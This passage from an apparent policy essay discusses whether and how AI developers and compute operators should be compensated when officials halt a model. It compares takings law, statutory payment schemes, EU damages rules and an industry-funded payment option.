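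Other courts may disagree. *Here’s the latest in a case we’ve been following* (2025) reports that landlords who sued over a similar ban in Los Angeles lost in the Ninth Circuit. They told the Supreme Court that their case would have survived in the Federal Circuit, but the Court declined to hear their appeal.

An ordinary halt order would not force an operator to house anyone, so *Darby* would help mainly with the question of authority. But if officials made an operator keep a halted tenant's work on its machines as evidence after the tenant had stopped paying, the operator could not rent out those machines, which is close to what happened to the landlords.

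Oddly, under *Darby*, a company could seek payment for an unauthorized order that officials gave in good faith, but it might have no takings claim if they deliberately broke an express prohibition. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is arguably such a prohibition. If officials used another law to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' text would let the developer ask a judge to block the order but not to award money for the days already lost.

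### Laws that provide payment

Section 706 of the Communications Act requires the government to pay just compensation when it uses or controls a network. The President decides the amount. An owner who thinks it is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest of what is owed. If the President offered $1 billion for a 45-day takeover of the reference facility, the operator could collect $750 million and sue for another $600 million to reach the full rental value. But this applies only to "use or control." An owner whose network the President only closes would have to bring an ordinary takings claim, so closing a network is cheaper for the government than running it.

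The Agriculture Department's payments to poultry farmers are a more useful model. When bird flu infects a flock, the department has the birds killed and pays the farmer for them. It does not pay for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak late gets less. Since December 2024, a farm that has had an outbreak must also pass a biosecurity audit to be paid for birds killed in a later one.

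In the EU, a company can claim damages for an unlawful act by the European Commission if the breach was sufficiently serious and directly caused the loss. Such claims rarely recover much. The French company Schneider Electric sought €1.66 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked a merger, and eventually received €50,000. The Court of Justice held in *FIAMM* (2008) that EU law provides no general right to damages for lawful legislation, and a developer would probably find it just as hard to get compensation for a lawful recall.

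Neither the U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides compensation for halts. A developer could probably still bring a takings claim, because it would be seeking money rather than challenging the order. Such a claim could matter most after a provisional order that lapsed before any court could review the facts. Hashim and colleagues mention no compensation in their comparison of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, but they report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions against other people.

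The July text of the FRONTIER Act also gives outside auditors a reason to stay silent when they are unsure. A licensed auditor would be immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, but the immunity does not clearly cover false alarms. A developer might therefore sue an auditor whose mistaken warning led to a halt. Congress should extend the immunity to warnings given in good faith.

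### Choosing a payment rule

Suppose officials stop a job that uses a quarter of the reference facility for 45 days, which costs $338 million in lost computing. Three possible rules would pay the following amounts:

| Rule | The tenant broke its license | False alarm, nobody at fault | Real danger, nobody at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payment for mistaken orders | $0 | $338 million | $0 |
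| Payment unless the licensee was at fault | $0 | $338 million | $338 million |

**No payment** is the simplest rule, and it protects taxpayers. It may not make officials bolder, though. NRC staff hesitated to close Davis-Besse early because of the cost to FirstEnergy, even though the NRC would not have owed the company anything. The rule also discourages candor, because a developer that reported something strange in a training run would risk a $338 million loss.

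**Payment for mistaken orders** seems fair, but it could make officials hesitate to order a halt and then resist lifting it. Lifting an order early might look like admitting a mistake, so they would have a reason to keep defending it. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a mistake. If an alarm was reasonable but tests later suggested that the model was safe, the parties could argue for years over whether the tests proved it was safe. This rule also does little to encourage candor, since a developer that honestly reported a real danger would get nothing.

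**Payment unless the licensee was at fault** encourages the most candor, as long as the law treats late reporting as a fault. Officials could also order a halt with less worry about ruining an innocent company. The objection is that the public would be paying a company not to endanger it. This is a serious concern when the developer chose to build the dangerous model, but much less so for an operator or neighboring tenant that had no part in the decision. The law should therefore judge each company's fault separately.

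**An industry fund** could meet that objection by making licensees pay instead of taxpayers. Under nuclear law, all reactor owners similarly contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its insurance covers. If licensed facilities had 15 gigawatts of capacity, a $338 million annual payment would cost them $22.5 million per gigawatt, less than a day's rent. Careful companies would subsidize careless ones unless companies with poor safety records paid more. Members might also lobby against halts to keep their fees down, so they should have no say in whether officials order one.

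When a halt was not the licensee's fault, the fund could cover costs that continue during the halt, such as debt payments, but not lost profits. If the fund did not cover the first two days, the 45-day halt would cost it about $230 million. A halted company would still lose money, but it would usually lose more by hiding the problem. When one tenant was at fault, the fund could pay the innocent operator immediately and recover the money from that tenant later.
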